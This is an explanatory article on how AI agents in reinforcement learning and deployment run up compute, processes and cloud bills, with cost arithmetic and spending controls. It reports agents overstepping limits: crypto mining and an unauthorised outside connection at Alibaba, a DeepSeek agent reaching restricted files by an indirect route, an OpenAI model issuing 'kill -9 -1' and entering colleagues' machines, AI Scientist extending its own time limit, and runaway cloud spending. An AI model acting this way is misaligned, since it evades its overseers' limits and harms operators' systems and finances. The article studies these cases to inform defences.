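# Runaway use of compute, processes and money by AI agents during reinforcement learning

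## How an agent in training comes to use up machines and money

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, most often a command shell, which is a text interface for giving a computer instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions behind the better attempts more likely. The commands the model writes during these attempts run on real machines and use processor time, memory and disk. In some setups, they can also rent more machines over the internet.

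Most of the machine time and money an agent uses in training is what the task needs. Runaway consumption is use that keeps growing, or continues after the task no longer needs it, until something stops it. The problem is older than AI. On the shared mainframes of the 1960s, operators metered processor seconds and charged them to the user's account, so a program stuck in an endless loop could become very expensive. Agents in training also run on shared machines, but now usually nobody reads a command before it runs.

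### One task, from sandbox to update

A common training task is to repair a bug in open-source software. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a task moves through the service that Amazon built for its own training runs. The task consists of a bug report, the code from before the repair, a set of tests, and an image, which is a ready-made bundle of the system files and libraries that the code needs.

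The platform uses the image to start a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands run. A container has its own files but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers on that host. A virtual machine has its own kernel but uses more memory and takes longer to start.

The model reads the bug report and writes a command, such as one that lists the files. It can only produce text, so a piece of software called the harness picks the command out of the text and passes it to the sandbox. In NVIDIA's version, described in *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026), a small server inside the container receives each command, runs it and sends back the output. Running a command starts a process, which is a running program with its own memory and its own number in the operating system's list. That process may start others.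 The model receives the output as text and writes its next command.

Dozens of these exchanges make up one rollout, which is a single attempt at the task. The record of a rollout is called a trajectory. Files, installed packages and running processes carry over from one command to the next.

When the agent stops, Amazon's trainer extracts its changes to the code, applies them to a clean copy in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. The result becomes the reward, a number that in the simplest scheme is one if the tests pass and zero if they fail. The platform then deletes both sandboxes.

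A single reward is a poor measure of an attempt, because some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), the dominant methods for training agents therefore compare attempts with one another. The model tries the same task several times, eight in some of Amazon's runs, and the trainer compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of the eight pass, training adjusts the model so that the actions in those two become more likely and the actions in the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) attributes much of a bug-repair project's failure to such groups. After each adjustment, the model returns to the tasks and the cycle repeats.

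The comparison reinforces or discourages a rollout as a whole, so if a successful attempt also left a server running, the agent becomes a little more likely to start that server again. A reward that depends only on tests also ignores processor time, memory and money. A repair that took five seconds of computing scores the same as one that took five hours, unless a limit cuts the longer one off.

### Why agents issue commands that nobody chose

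In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible action, and at every step the trainer samples one action according to those probabilities. *SERO* (2026) states this setup formally. The sampling is deliberately random, because a policy that always took its most probable action would never discover a better one. But random sampling also occasionally produces improbable commands, including bad ones.

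Even outside training, an agent's approach to the same task can vary from run to run. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured the resource use of ordinary coding agents. When they ran one task three times, they got three entirely different solutions, which took 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

A shell accepts any command and the agent may edit any file, so the agent has an enormous number of possible actions. Verma, who trained a 14-billion-parameter model to repair bugs, warns that "a free-acting bash agent will explore dangerous commands" (bash is the usual Linux shell).

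Their sandboxes at least had no network connection. *The Missing Half* (2026) reports that several open-source repositories for training on code use no sandbox, so a runaway command runs directly on the training machine.

Rare blunders become routine when a job runs enough commands. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single job at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. If each sandbox ran thirty commands, the job would run 960,000, and a blunder that occurs once in ten thousand commands would happen about 96 times.

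Those sandboxes also share hosts, with as many as 3,200 containers on one machine. They can be packed this tightly because a sandbox spends most of its time idle while the model generates its next command. The platform can therefore overcommit the machine, which means allocating more processor time and memory to the sandboxes in total than the machine has. This works as long as few sandboxes use their allocations at the same time.

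### How each kind of excess arises

The simplest case is a command that never ends. `while true; do :; done` makes the shell loop forever doing nothing, which keeps one processor core fully busy. `cat`, typed without a file name, also never ends, but it uses almost no processor time because it is waiting for input. The two look alike to the agent because neither prints anything.

A rollout's own time runs out first. *AdaPRA* (2026) warns its data-science agent in the instructions that a single slow command can use up the entire attempt. A small mistake can cause this, such as leaving out the word chosen to mark the end of a block of text entered in the shell. The shell then keeps waiting for that word. When Yan and colleagues entered a block without its end word in an older version of their software, the call hung for 300 seconds. A busy loop also takes processor time from other rollouts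 on an overcommitted host.

An agent can also create a loop by issuing the same command repeatedly, even if each run ends promptly. Zheng and colleagues counted up to 56 consecutive runs of the same test command, and in the worst case such repeats left 502 MB of memory unreleased.

Processes that multiply can overload a machine quickly. `make -j` compiles a program with no limit on how many compilers run at once, which is harmless on a small project but can overwhelm a machine on a large one. The number of processes grows even faster when a program starts copies of itself. If every copy starts one more in each round, one process becomes 2, then 4, then 8, and reaches 1,048,576 after 20 rounds. Engineers call this a fork bomb, after `fork`, the Unix call that duplicates a process. This can happen by accident if a script starts two helpers by running its own file but lacks the line that stops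 each helper from doing the same.

Process numbers usually run out before memory does, which is why the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* calls them a fundamental resource. A long-standing Linux default allows 32,768, a limit that a program that doubles its processes each round reaches in fifteen rounds. Containers on one host share the same kernel's supply, so unless a quota limits the program, other rollouts on that host can't start even a command that lists files. An operator also can't easily open a new shell to stop the program, because the shell needs a process number too.

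Background jobs are a slower problem, and a normal part of the work. `python3 -m http.server &` starts a small web server, and the final `&` hands the shell back at once while the server keeps running. An agent that tests a website needs something like this, and the prompt in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) tells its agent to run potentially endless commands in the background. The difficulty is remembering to stop them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* describes a terminal

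 in which processes continue between the agent's actions, and where, as that 2026 paper points out to the agent, an unchanged screen does not mean that a command has finished.

Stopping the visible process may not be enough either. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of a development server that starts separate file-watching processes, which is why its harness kills the whole process group. In Amazon's tests, older code left up to two child processes running after a timeout. Killing the group fixed most cases but missed a child that had moved into its own session. Leftover processes mainly hold memory, and the first effect is that later commands in the same rollout run short of it. Other sandboxes on the host also have less memory available until that sandbox is shut down.

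When agents install packages, disk space runs out first. `pip install torch` downloads a popular machine-learning library and, on a typical Linux machine, several gigabytes of supporting files for graphics cards. The task images that Zheng and colleagues used were between 2.9 and 17.3 GB each, but a platform like DeepSeek's can keep one read-only copy of an image for many sandboxes. Whatever an agent installs goes into a writable layer that no other sandbox shares. A thousand agents on one host that each installed the same 5 GB package would therefore write 5 TB, which is most of the 5.8 TB of local storage on the machines where Huang and colleagues tested containers.

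Sandboxes that share a disk may slow each other down well before it is full, because they compete for access to it when many unpack files at once. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a training system for coding agents, keeps the temporary files from unpacking in memory to reduce this competition, but this uses more memory.

An agent can fill a machine's storage or memory just by printing output, without installing anything. The command `yes`, for example, prints the letter y on line after line until something stops it. A harness normally records what a command prints, and where it keeps the record determines whether storage or memory runs out. DeepSeek's platform kept the record in storage, and one agent's `yes` filled tens of gigabytes. Amazon's older code hit a memory limit instead. In a test with an endless stream, it reached 2 GiB and crashed after 9.63 seconds. Log files grow in the same way, though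 usually more slowly. The problem stays within one rollout if the record counts against that rollout's own allowance, but a record on a shared disk affects other rollouts too.

Paid services differ from all of these because the consumption happens outside the sandbox. The command `aws ec2 run-instances`, followed by a description of the machine, rents a virtual machine from Amazon's cloud. The command returns within seconds, but the machine runs up charges until someone shuts it down, and deleting the sandbox doesn't do that. The rollout may well succeed despite the charges to the account holder.

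For this to happen, the agent needs a network connection and credentials. Nobody has to provide the credentials deliberately, because a rented cloud machine can fetch its own from an internal address called the metadata service. Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes in two of their four production campaigns could obtain access tokens for that service. They deliberately did not test whether a sandbox could then fetch the credentials.

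### Mistake, choice or fault

The cause of a full disk or a dead host is not clear from the failure itself. The agent may have made a mistake or used the resources as a means to something else, or the software around it may have failed.

An agent can do damage by mistake when an ordinary command has unintended effects. One of DeepSeek's agents searched every file on the system from the top directory down, and the search accessed a special kernel file, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Huang and colleagues attribute this and similar failures, including the endless `yes`, to common commands and slips, with no deliberate attempt to do damage.

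Heavy use counts as a choice here if it serves some end in the agent's actions, whether or not the model wants anything. The end may be the task itself. An agent that launches fifty searches in parallel can raise its chance of passing the tests, and training will strengthen the habit if it works. The end may also lie outside the task. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the agent model ROME diverted graphics processors meant for training to cryptocurrency mining, which no prompt had requested.

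Faults in the harness or platform can use up machines without any action by the agent. Yan and colleagues describe a trainer that requests a sandbox, stops waiting for it and requests another, while the cluster still creates the first one, which then runs with no agent in it. At the peak of one of their stress tests, the cluster held at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than there were places for agents. They also tested OpenSandbox, an open-source alternative, which left sandboxes running after 191 of 215 cancelled requests, though the sandbox lifetime was set to four hours instead of the default ten minutes.

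The distinction matters because training compares attempts within a group. If a platform fault kills a sound attempt and the trainer scores it zero, training makes sound actions less likely. Amazon's trainer retries the infrastructure failures it recognises, partly for this reason. If a trainer instead treats an agent's mistake as an infrastructure failure, the mistake remains as likely as before.

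Many cases have causes in both the agent and the software. The missing end word that hung a call for 300 seconds was a typical agent mistake, but the software caused the long wait. Amazon's engineers added a syntax check before execution, which took about four milliseconds to reject the inputs they had observed.

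## Incidents reported from training and research runs

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that researchers usually share stories of misbehaving AI systems informally rather than writing them up. The written accounts of runaway consumption tend to be a paragraph or two in a document about a broader subject. One comes from a team at Alibaba that was training an agent by reinforcement learning. The others come from a platform used for both training and evaluation, a company's internal use of its own model, and an automated research system whose underlying models were not being trained at the time.

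### The ROME agent at Alibaba

An Alibaba team trained ROME, an open-source agent model for programming and terminal work, on more than a million trajectories. *Let It Flow* reports that the first sign of trouble came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations by the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

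Mining means running a repetitive calculation for small payments in a digital currency. It has no natural end, and using more processors earns more money, so a mining program can occupy any amount of hardware until someone stops it.

The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a badly configured network rule. But the violations returned at irregular intervals over several runs. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team saw in the logs of those episodes that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

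The team concluded that the agent had diverted graphics processors (GPUs) from training to mining, which raised costs and created legal risks. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to a machine outside the company. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

The team describes a remedy that consists mostly of new training data. It went through the logs of the whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: harmful actions, disregard of set boundaries, and conduct that people could not trust or audit. It then built tasks with hidden temptations, such as a code-editing task that nudges the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. It also produced example trajectories that complete such tasks safely, for use in later training. Its account of the incident gives no count of mining episodes before or after this work,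 so there is no way to judge whether the new data helped.

The account also omits the number of GPUs, the hours they spent mining, the money involved and the share of episodes affected, and it includes none of the commands. The incident could have involved anything from one GPU mining for ten minutes to a hundred mining for a week. It is unclear whether the GPUs belonged to the agent's sandbox or to the trainer. The team's sandbox manager, ROCK, can restrict each sandbox's network access, but the account does not specify which restrictions were in force or how the traffic got past them.

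The paper is from December 2025 but got little attention until March 2026. Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that neither the researchers nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions. Semafor wrote in *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) that alarms went off and ROME "was stopped", but in the team's own account, the violations recurred over several runs before anyone connected them with the agent.

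A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* quotes a message from the social network X and describes it as Alibaba's follow-up. According to the message, the model was supposed to investigate unusually high processor use on a server as part of a security audit, but it departed from the task and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. Also according to the message, monitoring caught this immediately and nothing outside an isolated sandbox was affected.

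This appears to conflict with the paper, which describes repeated violations, an initial misdiagnosis and activity beyond the sandbox's intended boundary. The message may be about only one of several episodes. If it is about all of them, at least one of the two accounts is wrong on important points.

### What might explain the mining

The model doing the mining may not have been ROME. A commenter in the same discussion noticed that the incident appears in the part of the paper about preparing data, and that the resulting safety data went into "subsequent post-training", which suggests that the incident came before reinforcement learning. Larger models, including Claude and a 480-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, produced some of the trajectories from which ROME learned. If one of those models ran the miner, the incident involved a finished model at work and is not evidence about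 reinforcement learning. However, the paper also refers to training servers, reinforcement-learning records and behaviour that arose during "iterative RL optimization". This wording suggests that the model was ROME during training, though the paper never states this outright.

The most dramatic explanation is that the agent sought resources because they would serve its goal. Safety researchers have long argued that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as getting money or computing power, because these are useful for almost anything. They call this instrumental convergence. The LessWrong post gives this kind of explanation, saying that the model concluded money would help with its task and tried to get some.

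Other participants objected that the paper records no such reasoning. It calls the mining and the outside connection "instrumental side effects" of tool use, which is ambiguous because "instrumental" implies a means to an end and "side effect" implies a by-product. One participant reported that an AI-text detector had flagged this passage, unlike most of the paper, as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, but if this one was right, the word "instrumental" is poor evidence of what the team found in its logs, though the events described may still be real.

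Mining would help an agent pass its tests only if it could spend the proceeds on something useful, and there is no such spending in the account. If anything, mining on the GPUs that a task needs would slow the task down. Training could still have reinforced mining by accident if rollouts that included it happened to succeed.

ROME may simply have been imitating its training data. Language models learn from text that includes mining software, installation guides and reports about hijacked servers. ROME's training material drew on about a million code repositories, and the team also collected terminal sessions from developer forums. Such text often mentions a miner when it discusses unexplained processor use on a powerful server. An agent with a shell on such a server, faced with a question about that problem, could then produce mining commands because they are likely to follow in such text,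 even if they served no purpose. The security-audit story in the later message would fit this explanation well.

The third possibility is an outside attacker. A reply in *sfv's shortform*, another LessWrong thread, suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package. The reasoning is that the outside connection would be almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud, but very useful to an outsider looking for machines to mine on.

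The Alibaba team considered a break-in but moved away from that explanation after matching the traffic to the agent's tool calls. The match in timing does not exclude a malicious package, because an agent installs packages through tool calls and the traffic would have begun during the same episodes. The logs are better evidence, but the team describes them as showing steps that "led to" the network activity, which could mean either a command to start a miner or an ordinary installation with a miner hidden inside.

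Publishing the commands would probably settle this part of the dispute. The package theory looks doubtful if the agent wrote out the name of a mining program and an account for the payments, but strong if the log contains only a routine installation followed by mining traffic. A payment address copied from a public tutorial would suggest that the agent was imitating the tutorial, while one that had collected money from other hijacked machines would suggest an attacker. The team could also repeat the episodes with clean copies of every package and see whether the mining stopped.

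Separating resource-seeking from imitation would require further tests. One is to give the same tasks to the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If it mines cryptocurrency just as often, reinforcement learning did not create the behaviour. Another is to vary whether extra money or computing power would help with the task. An agent that seeks resources for a purpose should do so more often when they would help. An agent that imitates should respond more to incidental details, such as a mention of suspicious processes, whether or not extra resources are useful.

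According to the team, an agent's tool calls led to mining on machines meant for training, but the evidence so far doesn't establish a motive. An operator who wants to prevent a repeat has to consider both an agent that writes the mining command and one that unknowingly installs a package containing it. Approved package sources would protect only against the second.

### Ordinary commands at DeepSeek

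The failures on DeepSeek's platform have much clearer causes. Huang and colleagues report that in the search that crashed a kernel, the agent ran `grep`, a program that searches the contents of files, on the whole system. On Linux, that includes `/proc`, a directory whose entries look like files but hold no stored data. When a program reads one, the kernel generates the contents from information about the running machine. The search triggered the bug when it read `kpagecgroup`, an entry that lists the group of processes to which each page of memory belongs.

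The damage from such a crash depends on the type of sandbox. If the sandboxes are containers, the crash takes down every container on the machine, including those running agents that didn't cause it, and their rollouts fail. Only the one sandbox is lost if it runs in its own virtual machine. Huang and colleagues don't specify which type was involved.

Another agent's task was to exploit a software vulnerability. It was supposed to send its attack commands to a separate target machine, but it ran them inside its own container and crashed the kernel there.

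The endless `yes` command filled storage because DeepSeek's software keeps what each command prints so that users can collect it later. This is sensible for a test that runs for twenty minutes and prints a few pages, but at the rate of the endless stream in Amazon's test, 50 GB would accumulate in about four minutes.

After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, an agent tried to read them by an indirect route, apparently to find answers to its task. The attempt corrupted the filesystem's own records and forced it to shut down. The agent was clearly trying to reach the protected files, but nothing suggests that it was trying to cause damage.

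Huang and colleagues responded to the search for answers by tightening controls on files, internal communication channels and network access. They acknowledge that these controls are not a general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs. The platform also separates users from one another, which limits how far a kernel fault or a spike in resource use can spread but means that fewer sandboxes fit on each machine. They give no specific remedy when discussing the `yes` incident.

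These incidents may not all have happened during training, because the platform also runs evaluations and DeepSeek's agents use it to build new task environments. Huang and colleagues don't say which activity each failure came from. The commands are common enough that they could have come from any of the three, but only failures during training would feed back into the model.

### A command to kill everything at OpenAI

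OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which the company made available to a limited number of its staff. The model repeatedly got around restrictions, and OpenAI paused access. It then trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews a whole trajectory and can pause a session.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal sessions in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards missed one case in which many processes running `find`, a file search program, had become stuck and every shell command hung. The model responded with `kill -9 -1`, which immediately ends every process that the user has permission to kill. The `-9` gives those processes no chance to save their work or shut down properly.

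The command timed out and never executed, probably because of the same fault the model was trying to fix, since every other shell command was hanging too. If it had run, it would have killed the stuck searches and every other process the model had permission to kill on that pod (a container or small group of containers). Depending on the permissions, these could have included unrelated jobs or parts of the harness.

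OpenAI rated the incident low severity, which seems fair given that nothing happened. It is still instructive because the model was reacting to a real resource problem. OpenAI doesn't explain why the searches got stuck. One common cause on Linux is a network disk that stops responding. A process waiting for such a disk may not end until the disk responds, even after a kill signal. If that was the cause, the drastic command would have killed the healthy processes and left the stuck ones in place.

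In another case that the safeguards missed, the model found that a resource it had been using was gone. It then logged in to other running machines under its owner's name and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI could see no good reason for this. Nobody had assigned these machines to the model, but the report doesn't mention any heavy computing on them.

None of this happened in a training run, but the model involved had already received extra training and monitoring in response to earlier incidents. This is evidence that neither measure reliably prevents dangerous clean-up commands.

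### The AI Scientist, and a dispute about its instructions

The best-known early examples date from 2024, when Sakana AI and its academic partners introduced a system to automate machine-learning research. It used existing language models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did not learn from the runs. The models proposed an idea, edited an experiment script to test it and wrote a paper about the results. Each paper cost about $15, and one machine with eight GPUs ran most of the experiments for hundreds of papers in a week.

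*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports three kinds of excess in a system with "minimal direct sandboxing". In one run, the model added a line that made the experiment script launch another copy of itself, and the number of Python processes grew until a person intervened. If each copy starts one more and waits for it to finish, the number of processes grows steadily and much more slowly than in a fork bomb, but every waiting copy continues to use memory.

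In another run, the model changed the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the neural network's state, after every training step. The copies took up nearly a terabyte. The network need not be large for this to happen, since 10,000 copies of 100 MB each add up to a terabyte.

In the third kind of incident, when an experiment exceeded its time limit, the model sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. The researchers thought this had implications for AI safety because the model was bypassing a constraint they had imposed. Sakana AI described the self-starting script and the extended limit as the system trying to increase its chance of success.

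A LessWrong commenter who went through the released code gave a more mundane explanation for the self-starting script. In the model's instructions, "we" would run the experiment script after each change, meaning that the surrounding software would do so. The instructions also included a requirement, in capital letters, that the proposed change use the same command format. A model could easily take this to mean that its change had to include running the command. The model's comment on the edit, that the next experiment would now start automatically after the current one, fits that reading.

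The commenter also questioned the story about the time limit. The released instructions do not prohibit the model from changing the limit. A screenshot suggests that the limit was in the experiment script, which the model was supposed to edit. In the released version, the limit is in the harness, where the model cannot change it. The commenter saw the checkpoints as only a waste of storage.

This explanation is also open to doubt because the screenshots match none of the released experiment logs, and the time-limit code appears to come from an earlier version, which may have had different instructions. Dharna and colleagues, who include members of the original team, describe the setting as a controlled sandbox, which is difficult to reconcile with the 2024 paper.

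Still, ambiguous instructions explain the self-starting script better than a drive to multiply does. The model gave an ordinary reason for the edit, and the prompt was easy to misread. The time limit case is less clear. Another commenter compared the model to a junior engineer who raises a limit to get rid of an error message, and added that the result is worrying whatever the reason. A person who sets a two-hour limit wants the experiment to end after two hours, and a model that treats the limit like any other line of code defeats that purpose even without hostile intent.

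*The AI Scientist* recommends containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage. It also reports that the lack of guardrails had a benefit. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the system noticed the resulting error and fixed it. It could do this because it was free to edit the script, which also allowed it to extend its time limit. The released code enforces the time limit in the harness, so the system can still fix such errors but can't extend the limit.

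### Rates, causes and unnoticed cases

A list of incidents does not show how often failures occur relative to how much the agents ran. A failure that occurs daily on a DeepSeek cluster, which starts about three million sandboxes a day, might never occur in a small laboratory, even if the laboratory's agent were ten times as prone to it. Huang and colleagues report neither how often their failures occurred nor how many commands the agents ran, and the Alibaba team gives no frequency for the mining. Readers therefore cannot tell from these accounts which model is more wasteful, or whether waste increases as training proceeds.

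Causes are difficult to establish from a single trajectory, because the same model may act differently the next time. Replaying a session many times with one thing changed, such as the wording of the prompt, would be better evidence of cause. OpenAI's replays come closest to this, but they tested safeguards and did not isolate causes. The company cautions that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because it could not reconstruct the environment perfectly.

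The published cases are also a skewed sample. Dharna and colleagues selected their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, and companies have little reason to report minor waste of compute. Detection also depends on what is monitored. The Alibaba team discovered the mining because a firewall flagged its network traffic, which a miner needs to be paid. A pointless calculation on the same GPUs would have cost as much without producing any traffic to flag.

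## Agents that ran up cloud bills, and how spending is capped

Renting machines leaves a trace that a pointless calculation does not, because somebody eventually receives a bill. The documented bills come from agents deployed to do jobs for their operators, not from agents in training. The mining at Alibaba also raised costs, but on GPUs that the company already had. The cases below are therefore good evidence of how an agent can lose money, but they don't show how often agents in training buy anything.

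Bills also seem to be a small part of the damage that deployed agents do. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a count by the security company Cyera, includes 137 incidents in which an agent harmed a real system, lost money or acted without authority. Financial harm accounts for 10 of them according to the chart but 19 according to the text, and that category includes trading losses as well as runaway bills.

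### The agent that wanted to scan DN42

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise using the routing technology of the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 asked the administrators for help joining. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request, in which the account introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user wanted an index of the network. It had a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire.

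The volunteers sent it to the registration guide. Some suspected that "index" meant a port scan, in which a program contacts one address after another to see which services answer. Scans are fairly common on DN42 and many participants don't mind them, but most of the network's nodes are small rented servers.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failures. It chose five m8g.12xlarge machines, plus load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on request. AWS lists the m8g.12xlarge with 48 virtual processors, 192 GiB of memory and a 22.5-gigabit connection, so one machine would have reached the planned speed. People in the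 DN42 community thought a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

The operator stopped the agent about a day later, after several charges to a credit card. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS reduced to $1,894.

The five machines account for little of this. Vantage's *m8g.48xlarge*, a price listing, gives $8.617 an hour for a machine with 192 virtual processors. The 48-processor type would cost a quarter of that, about $2.15 an hour, and scaling up the two-processor price in Vantage's *m8g.large* gives the same figure. Five machines therefore cost $10.77 an hour, or $259 for a full day, which is 4% of the bill.

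The operator blamed the rest on repeated deployments. The agent had described its machines, load balancers and functions in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates everything in a template as one set. CloudFormation updates a set if the request uses its existing name, but a new name makes it create a second complete set and leave the first one running. The agent applied its template repeatedly and duplicated everything in it, so it probably used new names, perhaps because an earlier attempt had failed or seemed to have failed.

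It would take about 25 copies running for 24 hours to reach $6,531 from machines alone. That is about 126 machines with about 6,000 virtual processors, far more than AWS normally lets a new account run at once. Either this account had an unusually high allowance, or much of the money went on something else. Idle load balancers cost only a few cents an hour each. Traffic is a more likely cause, since AWS charges around nine cents per gigabyte leaving its network for the first 10 TB in a month. One hour at the planned 20 gigabits per second would move 9 TB and cost about $800. InfoQ doesn't give traffic figures or an itemised bill, so the split is unknown.

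The exact figures also rest on thin evidence. In a post for Waxell, a company that sells spending controls for agents, Kelly notes that the story relies on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, and that outsiders can't check the original messages. The operator announced the bill in an email that also asked for donations, which is a reason for some caution about the amount. It is not known whether the operator had set up a billing alert. The case is an example of spending without an effective control but, as Kelly points out, it does not prove that a working alert failed.

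The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", and also planned to restart with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. A better agent might have picked a smaller machine, but these restrictions would have helped no matter which agent was using the account.

### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

The other case, which involved no rented machines, comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered the report for a security news site in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells the incident at greater length in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

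In Churchill's account, an unnamed global financial company had an agent that found and resolved discrepancies in its ledger. The agent could read and write to the company's internal billing databases. It came across a corrupted null value, a damaged entry in a field that should have been empty, and called a formatting tool to deal with the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record without asking anyone for help, and each attempt led to more paid calls. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 of these calls, cost the company about $50,000 and disrupted live transactions.

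The agent averaged at least four calls a second. A large language model usually takes longer than a quarter of a second to complete a reply, so many calls probably ran in parallel. The calls cost about $3.33 each on average, but Churchill describes them only as high-cost, and they may have gone to a language model or to some other paid service. At a language-model price of, say, $5 per million tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), $3.33 would buy about 670,000 tokens. A call can get that large when an agent sends its whole history with every request, because the history grows with each failed attempt.

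The DN42 agent's machines kept costing money whether or not the agent did anything more, while the accounting agent incurred charges only when it made a call. Blocking further calls would have ended the accounting agent's spending at once. It would also have stopped the DN42 agent from creating more copies, but someone would still have had to delete the machines already running.

### How much money goes before an alert arrives

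Most cloud customers first protect themselves with a billing alert. They choose an amount, and the provider emails them when their charges pass it. The alert can arrive late because the provider has to calculate the charges first. AWS updates the billing data behind its alerts at least once a day. Its budgeting service refreshes up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update. AWS warns that costs may pass the threshold before the notice goes out and may keep rising afterwards.

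AWS can also act on a budget automatically, for example by withdrawing permission to create new resources in the account. Nobody has to read an email first, but the action depends on the same late data. Blocking new resources also leaves existing ones running.

Customers can choose to avoid some of the delay in tracking their spending. The data company Snowflake lets them refresh a budget every hour, but warns in *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) that this raises the compute cost of running the budget.

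The loss between crossing a limit and stopping the spending is easy to estimate:

loss after the limit = spending rate × delay

The delay lasts until the spending stops, so it includes the time someone takes to react. The DN42 bill averaged about $272 an hour over a day, and a 12-hour delay at that rate would cost $3,266. At $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent could have spent all the money before even Snowflake's hourly refresh arrived. Keeping the loss below $100 would have required stopping that agent within about seven seconds.

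Suppose a training job gives its agents a real cloud account, and one rollout starts the same five machines as the DN42 agent and leaves them on. That rollout would spend $10.77 an hour, and 1,000 parallel rollouts doing the same would spend $10,771 an hour.

| Delay after the limit | Loss from one rollout | Loss from 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | $0.90 | $898 |
| 1 hour | $10.77 | $10,771 |
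| 12 hours | $129 | $129,254 |
| 24 hours | $259 | $258,509 |

The limit also goes by much sooner. One rollout takes more than nine hours to spend $100, and a thousand take 33 seconds.

These figures are too low for a job that keeps starting new rollouts. If a new batch of a thousand rollouts starts every hour and each batch leaves its machines running, the number of running machines grows every hour. After 12 hours, twelve batches of machines have been left running, and the total cost is about $840,000 instead of $129,000. Because the hourly cost rises with each batch, doubling the delay roughly quadruples the loss.

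In practice, only some rollouts would leave machines running. If one in a hundred did, the losses would be a hundredth of these. That share will rise if training happens to reinforce this behavior.

AWS records requests to create machines within minutes of receiving them, long before the charges show up in the billing data, so alerts on these requests can be faster than billing alerts. InfoQ recommends them for anyone who gives an agent cloud credentials. These alerts bring the delay close to that in the first row of the table, provided that a program or a person responds immediately.

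### Limits that refuse the purchase

Refusing an expensive request is safer than noticing it quickly after it goes through. Cloud providers already do this with service quotas, which cap how much of each resource an account may have, such as the number of virtual processors running at once in one region. Kelly explains that AWS checks each request against these quotas, so it can refuse immediately, without billing data.

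A quota limits the rate of spending, not the total. An account with a quota of 16 virtual processors can spend at most about 72 cents an hour on m8g machines, but it can still cost over $500 if nobody checks it for a month. The quota also has to cover every expensive service the agent can reach, since a cap on processors would not have affected the accounting agent's 15,000 calls.

A program can also ask AWS for a higher quota. DevToCash's *Build an AWS Service Quota Agent* (2026) describes an agent that makes such requests, subject to approval and a hard cap. Without those precautions, an agent that reaches a quota could try to raise it, as The AI Scientist did with its time limit.

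An operator can issue a key that creates only small machines, or set a policy that forbids expensive types throughout an account. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends such restrictions to limit the damage an agent can do. They would have blocked the DN42 agent's first deployment. But 240 one-processor machines cost as much as the five large ones, so a restriction on size also needs a quota on the total.

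Schmidt also described a three-person agency whose AWS bill went from $10–15 a month to $14,000 in one day after a thief used its stolen keys. The agency had built a chatbot on a cheap language model and expected to pay less than $100, but the keys gave access to every model that AWS offered. A key limited to the cheap model would have reduced the damage whether a thief or a runaway agent was using it.

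None of these restrictions depends on how much a run has already spent. For that, the operator needs a hard spending limit, which a program checks before each purchase. Churchill argues that the accounting agent lacked such a limit. If one had stopped it at call 200, the loss would have been around $670.

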